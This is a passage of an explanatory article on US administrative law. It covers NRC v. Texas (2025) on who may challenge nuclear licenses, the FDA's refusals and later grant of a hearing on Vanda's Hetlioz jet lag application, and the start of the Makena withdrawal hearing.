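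The Supreme Court has continued to enforce the decision. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), it unanimously struck down another procedural requirement that the D.C. Circuit had added to the Administrative Procedure Act. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, it told courts to give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of environmental studies. Intervenors will find it harder to overturn a license on the ground that an environmental study left something out.

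Courts still check whether agencies have given adequate reasons. Hickman, Pierce and Walker's *Summer 2026 Update* (2026), a supplement to their administrative law casebook, includes two recent Supreme Court cases on the subject. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court suspended an air pollution plan because the EPA had probably failed to answer an important objection. *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) concerned the FDA's refusal to let two companies sell flavored e-cigarette liquids. The Court examined whether the agency had unfairly changed its requirements and largely sided with it.

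Hickman and colleagues also report that in June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that let Congress protect members of some independent commissions from being fired without cause. If the president can now dismiss NRC commissioners over policy, the White House will have more influence over the hearing procedures that *Vermont Yankee* leaves to the agency.

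## NRC v. Texas and who may appeal a license

A court can review the NRC's reasons for granting a license only if someone with a right to sue asks it to. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited that right to the applicant and the intervenors the NRC has admitted. Texas and a landowner had objected to a nuclear waste site, but the NRC had admitted neither as a party. The Court voted six to three to end their lawsuit without deciding whether the license was legal.

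### A waste store in an oil field

Spent nuclear fuel can stay dangerous for thousands of years. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as its permanent storage site and set January 31, 1998, as the opening date. The project has cost more than $15 billion, but opposition in Nevada and a lack of funding stalled it. About 100,000 tons of spent fuel now sit at current and former reactor sites, according to the Texas Tribune, and the total grows by more than 2,000 tons a year.

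Interim Storage Partners proposed to keep some of this fuel above ground in Andrews County, west Texas. The company is a joint venture of Orano USA and Waste Control Specialists, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Supreme Court rules against Texas in interim storage case* (2025). It planned to store at least 5,000 metric tons at first and perhaps 40,000 eventually, under a renewable 40-year license. The site is in the Permian Basin, the world's largest producing oil field.

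Fasken Land and Minerals grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells in the same region. When the NRC invited hearing requests in 2018, Fasken asked to intervene, citing possible contamination and harm to endangered species. The agency accepted that the license might affect Fasken's interests but decided the company had not raised an admissible contention. Fasken appealed to the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the refusal in January 2023 in a short, unpublished order. The company did not ask the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court to review that order.

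Texas never asked to intervene, but it sent comments after the NRC published a draft environmental impact statement in May 2020. Governor Greg Abbott warned that an accident or terrorist attack at the site could harm the whole country, and he asked the agency to deny the license. A state environmental agency was concerned that the temporary storage site would become permanent. Fasken also commented. The NRC responded to them in its final study, which devoted 173 of its 684 pages to public comments. The NRC granted the license in September 2021.

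Texas could have become a party fairly easily, since as the host state it did not have to prove standing. Haemer (2025), in *Supreme Court Confirms Limits of Federal Court Jurisdiction Regarding Nuclear Waste*, noted that Texas's contention could have raised a purely legal issue, such as the argument it later made in court. The rules also allow late intervention for good cause. Haemer, who teaches atomic energy law, thinks Justice Brett Kavanaugh was looking for such a cause when he asked at oral argument about the state's position. Texas's lawyer answered that the state had not changed its mind about the project, which did not explain why it had failed to intervene on time.

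### The Fifth Circuit cancels the license

Texas and Fasken sued in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. They argued that the NRC has no power to license a private facility to store spent fuel away from a reactor.

The court first held that nonparties could sue under its own precedent, which allowed anyone harmed by an agency's action to challenge it as *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the agency's legal powers. It then agreed with Texas and Fasken about the statute and canceled the license in August 2023. The full Fifth Circuit voted 9–7 against rehearing the case.

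Four other appeals courts had rejected this exception, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). One of them, the Tenth Circuit, did so in a case about the same license. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, an opponent could skip the NRC's hearing process, wait for the license, and then ask a court to cancel it.

### How the majority reached its decision

Kavanaugh's majority opinion began with the Hobbs Act of 1950, which governs court challenges to the NRC's final licensing orders and lets any "party aggrieved" by an order petition a court of appeals within 60 days. The Administrative Procedure Act, passed four years earlier, had let any "person" aggrieved by an agency's action sue. Kavanaugh treated the change of word as meaningful, as Antonin Scalia had in 1983 when he was an appeals judge. A party must have taken part in the agency's own case, so being aggrieved, for example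 by living next to the site, is not enough.

Under Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act, when an affected person requests a hearing, the NRC "shall admit any such person as a party" to the licensing case. Kavanaugh concluded that an outsider becomes a party only when the NRC admits it. The unions that fought the Lagoona Beach reactor met this condition, because the AEC had let them intervene before they sued.

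Texas answered that commenters count as parties when they challenge an agency's rules under the Hobbs Act, so they should count in a licensing case too. The majority replied that different proceedings can have different requirements for becoming a party, and section 189a sets a stricter one for licenses. It compared comments on an environmental study to an amicus brief, which lets an outsider advise a court without joining the lawsuit.

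By the same reasoning, residents who speak at one of the NRC's new public meetings on a reactor permit probably do not become parties, even though the agency calls the meeting a mandatory hearing. If they commented on the 2026 hearing rule, they may have a better chance of suing over the rule than over a license the NRC issues under it.

Fasken also argued that the NRC should have admitted it as a party. It said Section 189a requires only that the license may affect a person's interests, and that the agency's rules on contentions unlawfully demand more. The majority refused to consider this argument because Fasken had already appealed its exclusion to the D.C. Circuit and lost. Fasken had argued there that it satisfied the rules, not that the rules were illegal, and it could not challenge its exclusion again in another court.

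The remaining issue was the Fifth Circuit's exception. The Supreme Court had allowed a suit of this kind in *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), where a labor board had done something its statute specifically prohibited and no law provided for review. The majority kept the exception within those limits. A challenger must show that the agency acted entirely outside its powers and violated a specific prohibition. The exception is also unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate route to judicial review or has barred all other routes. Kavanaugh borrowed a lower court's description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt with little chance of success.

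Texas and Fasken did not qualify for the exception. The majority regarded their disagreement with the NRC over the reach of its general licensing power as an ordinary dispute about a statute, and they had another way into court, through intervention. Kavanaugh added that nobody had cited a precedent for starting such a suit in an appeals court. The three dissenters did not defend the exception.

### What each person can take to court

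The table applies the decision to five people with an interest in the same nuclear license.

| Person | Can they challenge the license? | Can they challenge anything else? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Yes, if the final order harms it, for example by denying the license. | It rarely needs to, since it is a party from the start. |
| Admitted intervenor | Yes, within 60 days of the final order. | It rarely needs to, since it can challenge the final order. |
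| Refused petitioner | No, unless the NRC or a court reverses the refusal. | Yes, the refusal to admit it. |
| Commenter who never petitioned | No. | No. The NRC has not refused it anything. |
| Silent neighbor | No. | No, for the same reason. |

The last two people could still ask to intervene late while the case is open, and would become refused petitioners if the NRC said no. The *ultra vires* exception is unlikely to help them after the license is issued, because the majority cited Texas's missed chance to intervene as a reason to deny it that exception.

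A petitioner refused entry to a licensing hearing must win an appeal of that refusal before any court will consider its objections to the license, and by then the deadline for challenging the license may have passed. The D.C. Circuit ruled on Fasken's exclusion 16 months after the NRC issued the license. If Fasken had won, it would have become a party long after the 60-day deadline. The majority did not explain how a petitioner in that position should meet the deadline. A careful lawyer might petition against the license in time and ask the court to put that case on hold, but the opinion does not guarantee that a court would agree.

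The licensed activity can also begin before the petitioner gets an answer. In June 2025 Beyond Nuclear, an antinuclear group, and four other organizations sought a hearing on a license amendment for the Palisades plant in Michigan, a closed reactor that its owner, Holtec, wants to restart. A licensing board found that they had standing but no admissible contention, and they appealed to the commissioners. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, its staff issued the amendment on October 30, 2025, while the appeal was pending, after finding that it posed no significant hazard.

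### Gorsuch's dissent

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, accepted for the sake of argument that only parties to the agency's proceeding can sue. But he thought Texas and Fasken were parties, because the hearing was only one part of that proceeding.

Before licensing the storage facility, the NRC had to complete a safety review and an environmental review and offer a hearing, all of which led to a single decision. Texas and Fasken submitted comments at the agency's invitation during the environmental review. The NRC responded to them in its final study, which it made part of the license documents. Lower courts already treat commenters as parties when an agency decides by notice and comment, and Gorsuch saw no reason to treat the environmental review differently.

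He also relied on the wording of section 189a, which provides for a hearing "in any proceeding" to grant a license. He reasoned that a hearing held *in* a proceeding cannot be the whole proceeding. Some licensing cases have no contested hearing, but every one has a safety review. Congress had required the NRC to admit affected people who ask for a hearing, but it had not said that asking for one was the only way to take part.

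Gorsuch's broadest objection was that the NRC writes the rules that determine who may sue it. Courts normally presume that Congress wants agency decisions to be open to review, and they hesitate to read a law as letting the executive branch block that review. Section 189a entitles any affected person to a hearing. The NRC had agreed that the license might affect Fasken, but it then used its own rules on contentions to shut the company out. Gorsuch compared this to "letting the fox guard the henhouse". The agency had turned away the other outsiders too, so nobody who opposed the license could challenge it in court.

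The majority replied that under section 189a a person is admitted as a party "to such proceeding", meaning the whole licensing case, so nobody can become a party to just the environmental part. It also said that Gorsuch had cited no authority for letting someone challenge an entire license by commenting on a related environmental study. Kavanaugh added that the NRC does not have the last word on who becomes a party, because a court can review every refusal. He wrote that the dissent wanted to give Texas and Fasken "a second or third bite at the apple", when Texas had not tried to intervene and Fasken had tried, appealed and lost.

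The majority has the better answer about Texas, because the state could easily have petitioned to intervene and did not. By the majority's account, neither Texas in its comments nor Fasken in its petition to intervene questioned the NRC's power to license the storage facility. If commenting were enough to allow an appeal, opponents could save their best legal argument for court, and the agency would have no chance to address it first.

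Fasken's position is harder to dismiss. It asked for a hearing on time, and the agency agreed that it had something at stake. The NRC rejected its contentions, so Fasken lost the hearing and the right to challenge the license, even on the separate question of whether the NRC had any power to grant one. A court reviewed the NRC's refusal to hold a hearing, but only to see whether the agency had applied its own rules properly.

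Nabil Shaikh, a federal appeals court clerk, takes a similarly divided view in The Regulatory Review's *A Merits Non-Dodge*. He thinks the majority was right that the Hobbs Act barred the suit, but finds Gorsuch most persuasive on the rules for intervention.

Those rules may now be easier to challenge. Gorsuch noted that the D.C. Circuit's 1990 decision upholding them relied partly on the now-overruled *Chevron*. He added that the challengers in 1990 had conceded that the strict standard was legal by itself and objected only to its combination with the limits on late filings. The majority cited the 1990 decision with apparent approval but did not rule on whether the rules are lawful. A refused petitioner who wants to challenge the rules must do so when appealing the refusal, which Fasken failed to do.

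### The question the Court left open

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the NRC may license private facilities to store spent fuel away from reactors. Both opinions discussed the question at length, but the majority's remarks do not bind later courts.

Those remarks favor the NRC. The Atomic Energy Act lets the agency license people to possess several kinds of nuclear material, and the NRC has long understood this authority to cover spent fuel. It issued rules for private storage away from reactors in 1980. Congress passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act two years later without changing them, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them in 2004. The majority also counted about ten privately owned storage sites that have no active reactor.

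Gorsuch answered that the 1982 Act allows temporary storage only at a reactor or at a facility the federal government owns. He said naming those two places would have been pointless if the NRC could license any site. He also disputed the majority's examples. Eight of the ten or so sites are former reactor sites, and another started out as a plant for reprocessing fuel. He wrote that the NRC appeared to have licensed only one earlier storage facility like the one in Texas, and nobody ever built it.

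Shaikh expects the NRC to win if the question comes up again, because six justices joined the majority's remarks. But an opponent would have to become a party before raising it.

### How courts have applied the ruling

The Fifth Circuit dismissed the Texas case on September 22, 2025. In its two-page opinion, *Texas v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the court repeated the state's warnings about the site and said it had faithfully followed its own precedent in its earlier ruling. It now understood *ultra vires* review to be unavailable whenever a person has another adequate path to court.

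A month later, in *Fasken Land and Minerals v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the Fifth Circuit likewise dismissed a challenge to a second license for lack of jurisdiction. The NRC had issued that license to Holtec in May 2023 for a similar storage facility in Lea County, New Mexico, and the Fifth Circuit had previously canceled it as well.

Beyond Nuclear used the route the majority recommended. It asked the NRC for a hearing on the Holtec store, and when the agency refused, it went to the D.C. Circuit and lost in 2024. It then asked the Supreme Court to review both the license and the refusal, arguing that the NRC had manipulated the hearing process. The Court declined to take the case in January 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Supreme Court nixes Beyond Nuclear’s CISF challenge* (2026). Declining a case does not endorse the lower court's decision, so the legality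 of the NRC's intervention rules remains open. But Beyond Nuclear's experience suggests that an opponent can follow the recommended route to the end and still never get a hearing.

The Hobbs Act also determines which court a challenger must use. In June 2026 a federal trial court in Michigan dismissed a suit over an exemption that the NRC had granted to help restart Palisades. The court held that only a court of appeals could review the exemption because it was related to a licensing proceeding, according to the Justice Department's *Court Dismisses Case Challenging Exemptions for Company to Restart Nuclear Power Plant* (2026). Kevin Kamps, spokesman for Beyond Nuclear, one of the plaintiffs, told Michigan Public (2026) that the exemption was illegal and unsafe, but the court did not rule on either claim.

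The government has tried to extend the "Hail Mary" test beyond nuclear law. In 2026, it relied on the test to defend President Trump's plan to replace the East Wing of the White House with a ballroom. The *Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union of the District of Columbia* (2026) responded that the test applies only where Congress has limited judicial review, and that elsewhere a court asks whether the law authorized the action. Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action* had made much the same distinction soon after the ruling. If that distinction is right, a license may be easier to challenge under a statute that does not mention court review than under one that reserves review for parties.

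### Two licenses and no stores

The Texas license is valid again, but Interim Storage Partners still has to take the state's opposition into account. On the day of the ruling, the company said it did not plan to continue "without the consent of the State of Texas", the Texas Tribune reported. Governor Abbott's office replied that the storage site would break state law and that he would not allow it.

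Holtec has paused its New Mexico project because of similar resistance there. In October 2025, the month the Fifth Circuit dismissed Fasken's case, the company ended its agreement with the local alliance that was to help build the storage site.

Kamps told the American Nuclear Society that Beyond Nuclear still hopes to stop both projects. He cited a spent fuel storage site planned for the Skull Valley Goshute reservation in Utah, which opponents blocked even though the NRC had licensed it and the courts had upheld the license.

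## When the FDA refuses a drug

Unlike Texas and Fasken, a drug company is a party from the day it applies, so it can appeal to a court if the FDA turns it down. But it has trouble getting a hearing before the refusal, because the FDA decides whether a request raises anything worth hearing and has routinely decided that it does not.

### After a complete response letter

When the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) declines to approve an application, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the defects. The company usually fixes them, sometimes by running another trial, and resubmits. The FDA aims to answer a resubmission within two months if the changes are small and six months if they are large.

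A company that thinks CDER misread good data can appeal to a more senior official through formal dispute resolution. If that official sides with the reviewers, the company can appeal to the next level. The officials work from the data CDER already had, and nobody testifies.

A company can also stop trying to persuade CDER and insist on a notice of opportunity for hearing. The FDA then has 60 days to approve the drug or issue the notice. The FDA's *Proposal To Refuse To Approve a New Drug Application Supplement for HETLIOZ* gave Vanda 30 days from publication to request a hearing. Supporting data and analyses had a separate deadline, which is 60 days under the FDA's rules.

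The statute gives the FDA 180 days to approve a drug or offer a hearing, unless the company agrees to wait longer. FDA rules treat a company that receives a complete response letter as having agreed until it resubmits, withdraws or asks for the notice offering a hearing. Vanda Pharmaceuticals is challenging those rules in court. Other companies have less reason to object, since an agency forced to decide by day 180 might refuse more often. Approvals can also take longer than 180 days. Vanda says it applied on December 30, 2024, to sell a motion sickness drug, and that the FDA approved the drug about a year later.

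### The test for granting a hearing

Section 12.24 of the FDA's rules sets conditions that resemble the NRC's requirements for contentions. A company asking for a hearing must:

- raise a genuine and substantial dispute of fact, since disputes about law or policy do not qualify;
- identify specific, reliable evidence that could settle it;
- submit enough evidence to justify settling it in the company's favor, if that evidence holds up at the hearing;
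- show that winning the dispute would justify approving the drug.

Under section 314.200, which covers new drugs, the FDA enters summary judgment against the company if it "conclusively appears" from the record that no such dispute exists. Civil courts also use summary judgment to end cases without a trial.

Expert argument about the results would not help a company whose only trial had no control group, because the statute requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations". If the trial did have a control group, and experts disagreed about whether the trial's questionnaire measured fatigue, the company would have a dispute of fact.

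### How a formal hearing runs

Part 12 of the FDA's rules governs the hearing. The FDA first publishes a notice identifying the factual issues. Other people can then join by filing a notice of participation, even though they had no right to demand the hearing.

A presiding officer, such as an administrative law judge, holds a conference to organize the case, and the participants disclose their data. Witnesses give most of their direct testimony in writing. The officer can allow live cross-examination when written evidence would not be enough to establish the facts. The company has the burden of proving that its drug is safe and effective.

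CDER's scientists defend their refusal, so they oppose the company, whereas the NRC staff often support a reactor applicant.

The presiding officer then writes an initial decision, which the participants can appeal to the FDA Commissioner. If the Commissioner refuses approval, the company has 60 days to petition for review in the D.C. Circuit or the court of appeals for the region where it is based. The court must accept the agency's factual findings if the record adequately supports them.

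The court will also ignore most objections that the company never raised with the agency. Vanda made a constitutional argument to the D.C. Circuit that the Principal Deputy Commissioner had no authority to sign the final refusal, but lost it because it had not raised the point with the FDA.

### Four thousand old drugs

Until 1962, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Congress then required proof of effectiveness and applied the requirement to drugs the FDA had cleared since 1938.

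The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to organize expert panels, which reviewed about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 drugs. The panels found that about 70 percent of the claims lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness. Before the FDA could withdraw a drug, it had to offer the manufacturer an opportunity for a hearing, so it faced thousands of potential hearings.

In May 1970 the FDA issued rules that defined an adequate and well-controlled trial and allowed summary judgment against companies that had none. The definition made summary judgment practical, because an official could often see from the papers alone that a study had no proper control group.

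The Supreme Court reviewed this system in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973). Hynson made Lutrexin, a drug with uses including menstrual pain and threatened miscarriage. The FDA had withdrawn the drug's approval without a hearing. The Court upheld the FDA's use of summary judgment in general. It reasoned that Congress could not have meant to require a hearing when a company's own submission shows that it cannot succeed. Automatic hearings would also have kept the FDA from removing ineffective drugs from the market.

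But Hynson won its own case because the Court thought the company had submitted enough evidence about Lutrexin to deserve a hearing. The FDA could still deny hearings, but judges would check whether the evidence against a company was as conclusive as the agency said.

Later cases made that check depend partly on how precise the FDA's standard was. Judge Garcia explained in Vanda's case that the D.C. Circuit defers most to the FDA when a company has failed to meet a precise rule. When the FDA relies on a general standard, such as "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, the court asks whether the company's evidence is "conclusively deficient". In 1979 the court found that American Cyanamid had raised a genuine dispute because experts disagreed about how to interpret its trials.

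### What Vanda's trials measured

The FDA first approved tasimelteon, sold as Hetlioz, on January 31, 2014, for non-24-hour sleep-wake disorder, in which a person's body clock drifts out of step with the day. On October 16, 2018, Vanda applied to add jet lag as an approved use, according to the FDA (2022).

Vanda submitted five trials and relied mainly on three. Each of the three used recordings of brain activity to measure its primary endpoint, the result chosen to answer the trial's main question. The endpoint was either how quickly people fell into lasting sleep or how well they slept in the first two-thirds of the night. All three showed a statistically significant improvement.

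For the secondary endpoints, volunteers rated how alert they felt. The scales included the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a numbered list running from very alert to very sleepy, and a visual analog scale, on which a person marks a point along a line.

CDER's letter of August 16, 2019, questioned whether the sleep measurements captured the main problems of jet lag. It also judged the Karolinska scale "not fit-for-purpose". The FDA later explained that a treatment for jet lag had to improve two things:

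1. insomnia or daytime sleepiness, with less total sleep, after crossing at least two time zones;
2. impaired functioning, general malaise or physical symptoms within a day or two of travel.

It took this definition from the International Classification of Sleep Disorders, the standard reference for diagnosing the condition. In the FDA's view, Vanda's trials at best showed an effect on sleepiness.

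As a fallback, Vanda asked the FDA to approve Hetlioz only for the insomnia that comes with jet lag. The agency refused because it does not consider narrower uses that a company first requests after a complete response letter. Vanda said that it had raised the idea informally before the letter and that the FDA had discouraged it.

Two senior officials upheld CDER's refusal and rejected Vanda's request for an advisory committee. According to the FDA, one of them, Dr. Thanh Hai, said the agency had given the company "very clear advice" on whom to study and what to measure. If she was right, Vanda could have avoided much of the later dispute by designing its trials differently.

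### A court order on delay

Vanda sued in September 2022 to make the FDA publish the hearing notice. The notice appeared the next month, but the case continued. The table compares the time limits with what happened, counting from the FDA's published dates. (The FDA dates Vanda's request for the notice to July 1, 2022, while the D.C. Circuit put it in June.)

| Step | Limit | Vanda's application |
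|---|---:|---|
| Approve the drug or offer a hearing | 180 days from filing, unless extended by agreement | Notice published after 1,456 days |
| Respond to the request for a notice | 60 days | Notice published after 102 days |
| Begin any hearing | 120 days from the notice, unless extended by agreement | Hearing refused after 506 days; now set to begin after 1,525 |

In January 2024, a federal trial court in Washington ruled that the FDA had violated the statute. Vanda Pharmaceuticals says the judge ordered the agency either to resolve the application or to begin a hearing by March 5. The FDA complied on February 29 by denying the hearing and refusing to approve the drug.

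The order got Vanda an answer after years of waiting, but it could not get the company a hearing. If an agency may lawfully deny a hearing, it can always meet such a deadline by issuing a denial.

### The argument over the experts

Vanda's petition for review of that refusal depended on whether its experts had raised a genuine dispute. The most important disagreement was about daytime functioning, where the FDA said Vanda had simply "assumed" a connection between feeling alert and functioning well.

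Vanda's declarations contained much more than that. Dr. Daniel Combs cited research in which Karolinska scores tracked cognitive performance. Dr. Thomas Roth identified five earlier jet lag studies that had used the scale. The FDA objected that two of the studies Vanda cited used Swedish or Chinese volunteers, and that another labeled the answers differently. It also doubted that volunteers would understand "rather alert" as less alert than "alert", even on a numbered scale. The D.C. Circuit found that last claim implausible on its face.

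The FDA had a better argument about statistics. Vanda had not specified in advance how it would analyze some of its secondary results. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a test of a useless drug comes out positive about one time in twenty. In ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Committing to an analysis beforehand prevents a company from picking out a result that was positive by chance.

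Dr. Platt responded for Vanda by combining the three trials in a meta-analysis and arguing that the risk of a false positive was negligible. The FDA's decision barely addressed this analysis. In a footnote, it cited a response from CDER, which the court regarded as one side of a disagreement between experts. Garcia accepted that many of the FDA's statistical concerns might be valid, and that such a flaw could justify denying a hearing if the agency explained it fully and the company had no real answer.

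The D.C. Circuit therefore set aside the refusal on August 15, 2025, and sent the case back to the FDA. It did not find that Hetlioz works for jet lag, and it upheld two of the FDA's most important choices, requiring evidence on both kinds of symptom and refusing to consider the narrower use. Vanda still has to prove that the drug improves how people function the next day.

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *The Demise of FDA’s Administrative Summary Judgment Standard* (2025) warned of a possible "avalanche" of challenges to the agency's routine denials. The title overstates the ruling, since the court held that the FDA may still use summary judgment. But the agency can no longer dismiss a detailed expert declaration by calling it an assumption.

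### A second refusal, then a hearing

To try to avoid the hearing, Vanda agreed in October 2025 to pause the case, and the FDA agreed to review the application again by early January.

CDER refused it again. According to Vanda, as reported in Fierce Pharma's *Vanda's shares drop after 2nd FDA rejection for Hetlioz*, the agency acknowledged "positive efficacy" in the trials but found them not "sufficiently analogous to actual jet travel". Two of the three main trials took place in a laboratory, without a flight.

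The objection was scientifically reasonable, but it was a poor reason to deny a hearing. The FDA had already raised it in the 2024 decision, and the D.C. Circuit had noted that Vanda's experts answered it in detail. The court considered it another factual dispute.

Vanda Pharmaceuticals asked the Commissioner to resume the hearing process, and the Commissioner's office agreed in a letter dated March 2, 2026. In its announcement, *Vanda Announces FDA Grants Landmark Hearing for HETLIOZ® in Jet Lag Disorder* (2026), the company called this the first drug approval hearing in over 40 years. That claim excludes hearings on withdrawing approved drugs, which the FDA has held more recently.

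The FDA's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Grant of Hearing Request* (2026), published on June 3, gave anyone who wanted to participate until July 6 to say so. It scheduled the prehearing conference for July 20 and set August 3 as the deadline for disclosing data. In July the judge set the hearing to begin on December 14, 2026, and Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2026) expected it to last five days. The hearing has not yet taken place. If it begins on schedule, it will start more than eight years after Vanda applied.

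Vanda's success has not made hearings routine. Later in March, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Rejects Hearing for Stomach Paralysis Drug Tradipitant*, the FDA posted its refusal to hold a hearing on another Vanda drug, tradipitant, for a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly. Vanda has challenged that refusal in the D.C. Circuit, along with the refusal of a hearing on Hetlioz for insomnia.

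### Why companies rarely insist

A company cannot sell the drug for the refused use while it contests the refusal, and a hearing may not resolve CDER's objection. If CDER thinks a trial measured the wrong thing, the company can run a new trial that measures the right one, whereas a hearing can only test existing evidence. The company also has to prove its case to an agency that has already turned it down, and even if it wins before the judge, the Commissioner can reverse the decision.

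The drug may also lose value in the meantime. By January 2023 the FDA had approved a generic version of Hetlioz, and Vanda was fighting that approval in court. Vanda's Hetlioz sales fell from $37.1 million in the first half of 2025 to $21.5 million in the first half of 2026, although the company says the second figure excludes about $7 million in late June orders. Even if Vanda wins the right to sell Hetlioz for jet lag, that right may be worth much less than it would have been in 2019.

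Companies may also fear that a public fight will damage relations with the officials who review their next product. Vanda has been unusually willing to take that risk. Between April 2022 and July 2024, it filed eighteen lawsuits just to obtain FDA records. The agency still approved two other Vanda drugs between December 2025 and March 2026. Open conflict therefore does not make approval impossible, though one company's experience is too little evidence to call the fear groundless.

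The FDA's habit of refusing hearings also discourages companies from requesting them. A company's lawyers can expect to spend years arguing about whether a hearing should happen, and they have almost no modern examples to help them predict how it would go.

### Should the FDA hold more hearings?

The FDA's case for holding few hearings starts with its workload, because scientists who prepare testimony about a rejected drug have less time to review others. If every rejected applicant could force a hearing, even applicants with hopeless data could use the threat of one as leverage. And if a trial did not properly test next-day functioning, cross-examination cannot supply the missing measurement, so patients would benefit more from a better trial than from a week of argument about the old one.

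Vanda argued that section 505 entitled it to an automatic hearing because it says a hearing "shall commence" if the applicant accepts the opportunity for one. The D.C. Circuit read those words as setting a timetable for hearings that do take place. It relied on *Hynson*, which had allowed summary judgment under very similar wording elsewhere in the same section.

The company's practical argument is stronger. The same agency that rejects a drug also decides whether the company's objection is serious. In Vanda's case, the FDA misdescribed the evidence when it made that decision, and the company had to go to an appeals court to get the error corrected. At a hearing, CDER's scientists would have had to answer Combs, Roth and Platt directly.

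The workload argument has also weakened since 1973. The Supreme Court was worried about the thousands of old drugs the FDA had to review at once, but today a company only occasionally contests a refusal this far. More companies would probably request hearings if the FDA granted them more readily, but it could grant them in close cases like Vanda's without granting them to everyone.

It could also make more cases easy to decide on paper by writing precise standards in advance. If a regulation had required jet lag trials to include a particular test of next-day performance, and Vanda had left it out, the FDA would have had a strong basis for summary judgment. But this approach would be less flexible, because a company with a better way to measure the same symptom would first have to persuade the agency to change or waive its rule.

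## Withdrawing an approved drug: the Makena hearing

When the FDA wants to withdraw an approved drug, the company can usually keep selling it until the dispute ends, whereas Vanda cannot sell Hetlioz for jet lag while it argues with the FDA. A slow withdrawal procedure therefore favors the company. In 2019 a large trial found no benefit from Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, but its maker could keep selling it until the FDA removed it in 2023.

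### Early approval and its price

Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug early based on a substitute measure of benefit, such as tumor size, on condition that a later trial confirms the benefit. The FDA created it by regulation in 1992 for serious and life-threatening diseases, and Congress wrote it into law in 1997. A company still needs substantial evidence that its drug affects the substitute measure, but it is uncertain whether that effect helps patients live longer or feel better.

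In return for early approval, companies accept a faster withdrawal process. The FDA can use it if the later trial fails to confirm the drug's benefit, or if other evidence shows that the drug has not been proven safe or effective. In the FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022), CDER described this power as a counterbalance to early approval.

The FDA's power to withdraw an approved drug is hard to use. By the time a confirmatory trial fails, the company has years of sales to protect and doctors are used to prescribing the drug. Approval also makes the trial harder to run, because patients who join may get a placebo, while those who stay out can get the drug. And the statute provides only that the FDA "may" withdraw approval, so a company can admit its trial failed and still argue for keeping the drug on the market.

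Some companies never finish the required trial. *Makena Withdrawal* (Brennan, 2019) cites Luveris, a fertility drug whose approval the FDA withdrew in 2016 for that reason.

### Two trials with opposite results

Makena is a synthetic hormone that the FDA approved for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously had a spontaneous preterm birth (before 37 weeks). They received weekly injections from the fourth or fifth month of pregnancy until week 37 or delivery.

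Two trials tested Makena in these women. Both randomly assigned about two women to the drug for every one to a placebo, and neither the women nor their doctors knew who was getting which. Each pair of percentages in the table lists Makena first and the placebo second.

| | First trial (Meis) | Confirmatory trial (PROLONG) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1999–2002 | 2009–2018 |
| Women | 463 | 1,708 |
| Location | 19 U.S. university centers | Nine countries; 61% of the women were in Russia or Ukraine and 23% in the U.S. |
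| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% vs. 55% | 23% vs. 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% vs. 31% | 11% vs. 12% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% vs. 20% | 5% vs. 5% |
| Newborn died or had a serious complication | 11.9% vs. 17.2%, not statistically significant | 5.4% vs. 5.2% |

The FDA had doubts about the Meis trial from the start. The trial's investigators had set out to measure when babies were born, and the company added the analysis of newborns' health later, at CDER's request. In 2006 an advisory committee voted 16 to 5 that measuring births before 37 weeks was not an adequate substitute for measuring harm to the baby. The FDA did not approve Makena in its first two reviews. By the third, new research had shown that babies born only a few weeks early did worse than full-term babies, and the agency granted accelerated approval on February 3, 2011.

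The placebo group's rate of early delivery was also unusually high. The investigators had expected 37 percent, but 55 percent of the women delivered early. Among women on Makena, the rate was 37 percent, exactly what was expected without treatment. One possible explanation is that the drug had no effect and the placebo group's rate was high by chance, which is why a second trial mattered so much.

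PROLONG started before the approval, but American women became harder to recruit afterwards. The last study visit was in October 2018. According to Brennan, Amag Pharmaceuticals bought Makena in 2014 for $675 million and earned more than $1 billion from it while the trial was running. On March 8, 2019, Amag announced that PROLONG had failed.

### A divided committee

The FDA took the results to an advisory committee on October 29, 2019. All 16 voting members agreed that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit to newborns, and 13 of them found no substantial evidence that Makena reduced preterm births.

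The committee then had to recommend one of three options listed in the FDA's *Draft Questions* (2019): withdraw the drug, keep it on the market and require another trial, or keep it without one. Nine members voted to withdraw it, and seven voted to keep it and require another trial. At least four of those seven therefore wanted to keep a drug whose effectiveness they considered unproven.

Amag pointed out that five of the six members who practiced obstetrics had voted to keep Makena. *Preterm births* (Mahase, 2019) reported that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists also warned that removing it could be a mistake. The doctors' reluctance is understandable, since they had no other approved drug to offer a woman who had already lost a premature baby.

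### How the hearing worked

CDER proposed withdrawing Makena on October 5, 2020, and offered Amag a hearing. Amag had 15 days to request one and did so in nine. Covis Pharma then acquired Amag and took over the case.

The FDA granted the request in August 2021. Preparations took another 14 months, according to *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023). Witten, the presiding officer, settled disputes over documents, drafted the questions for the expert panel, and asked both sides what expertise the panel needed.

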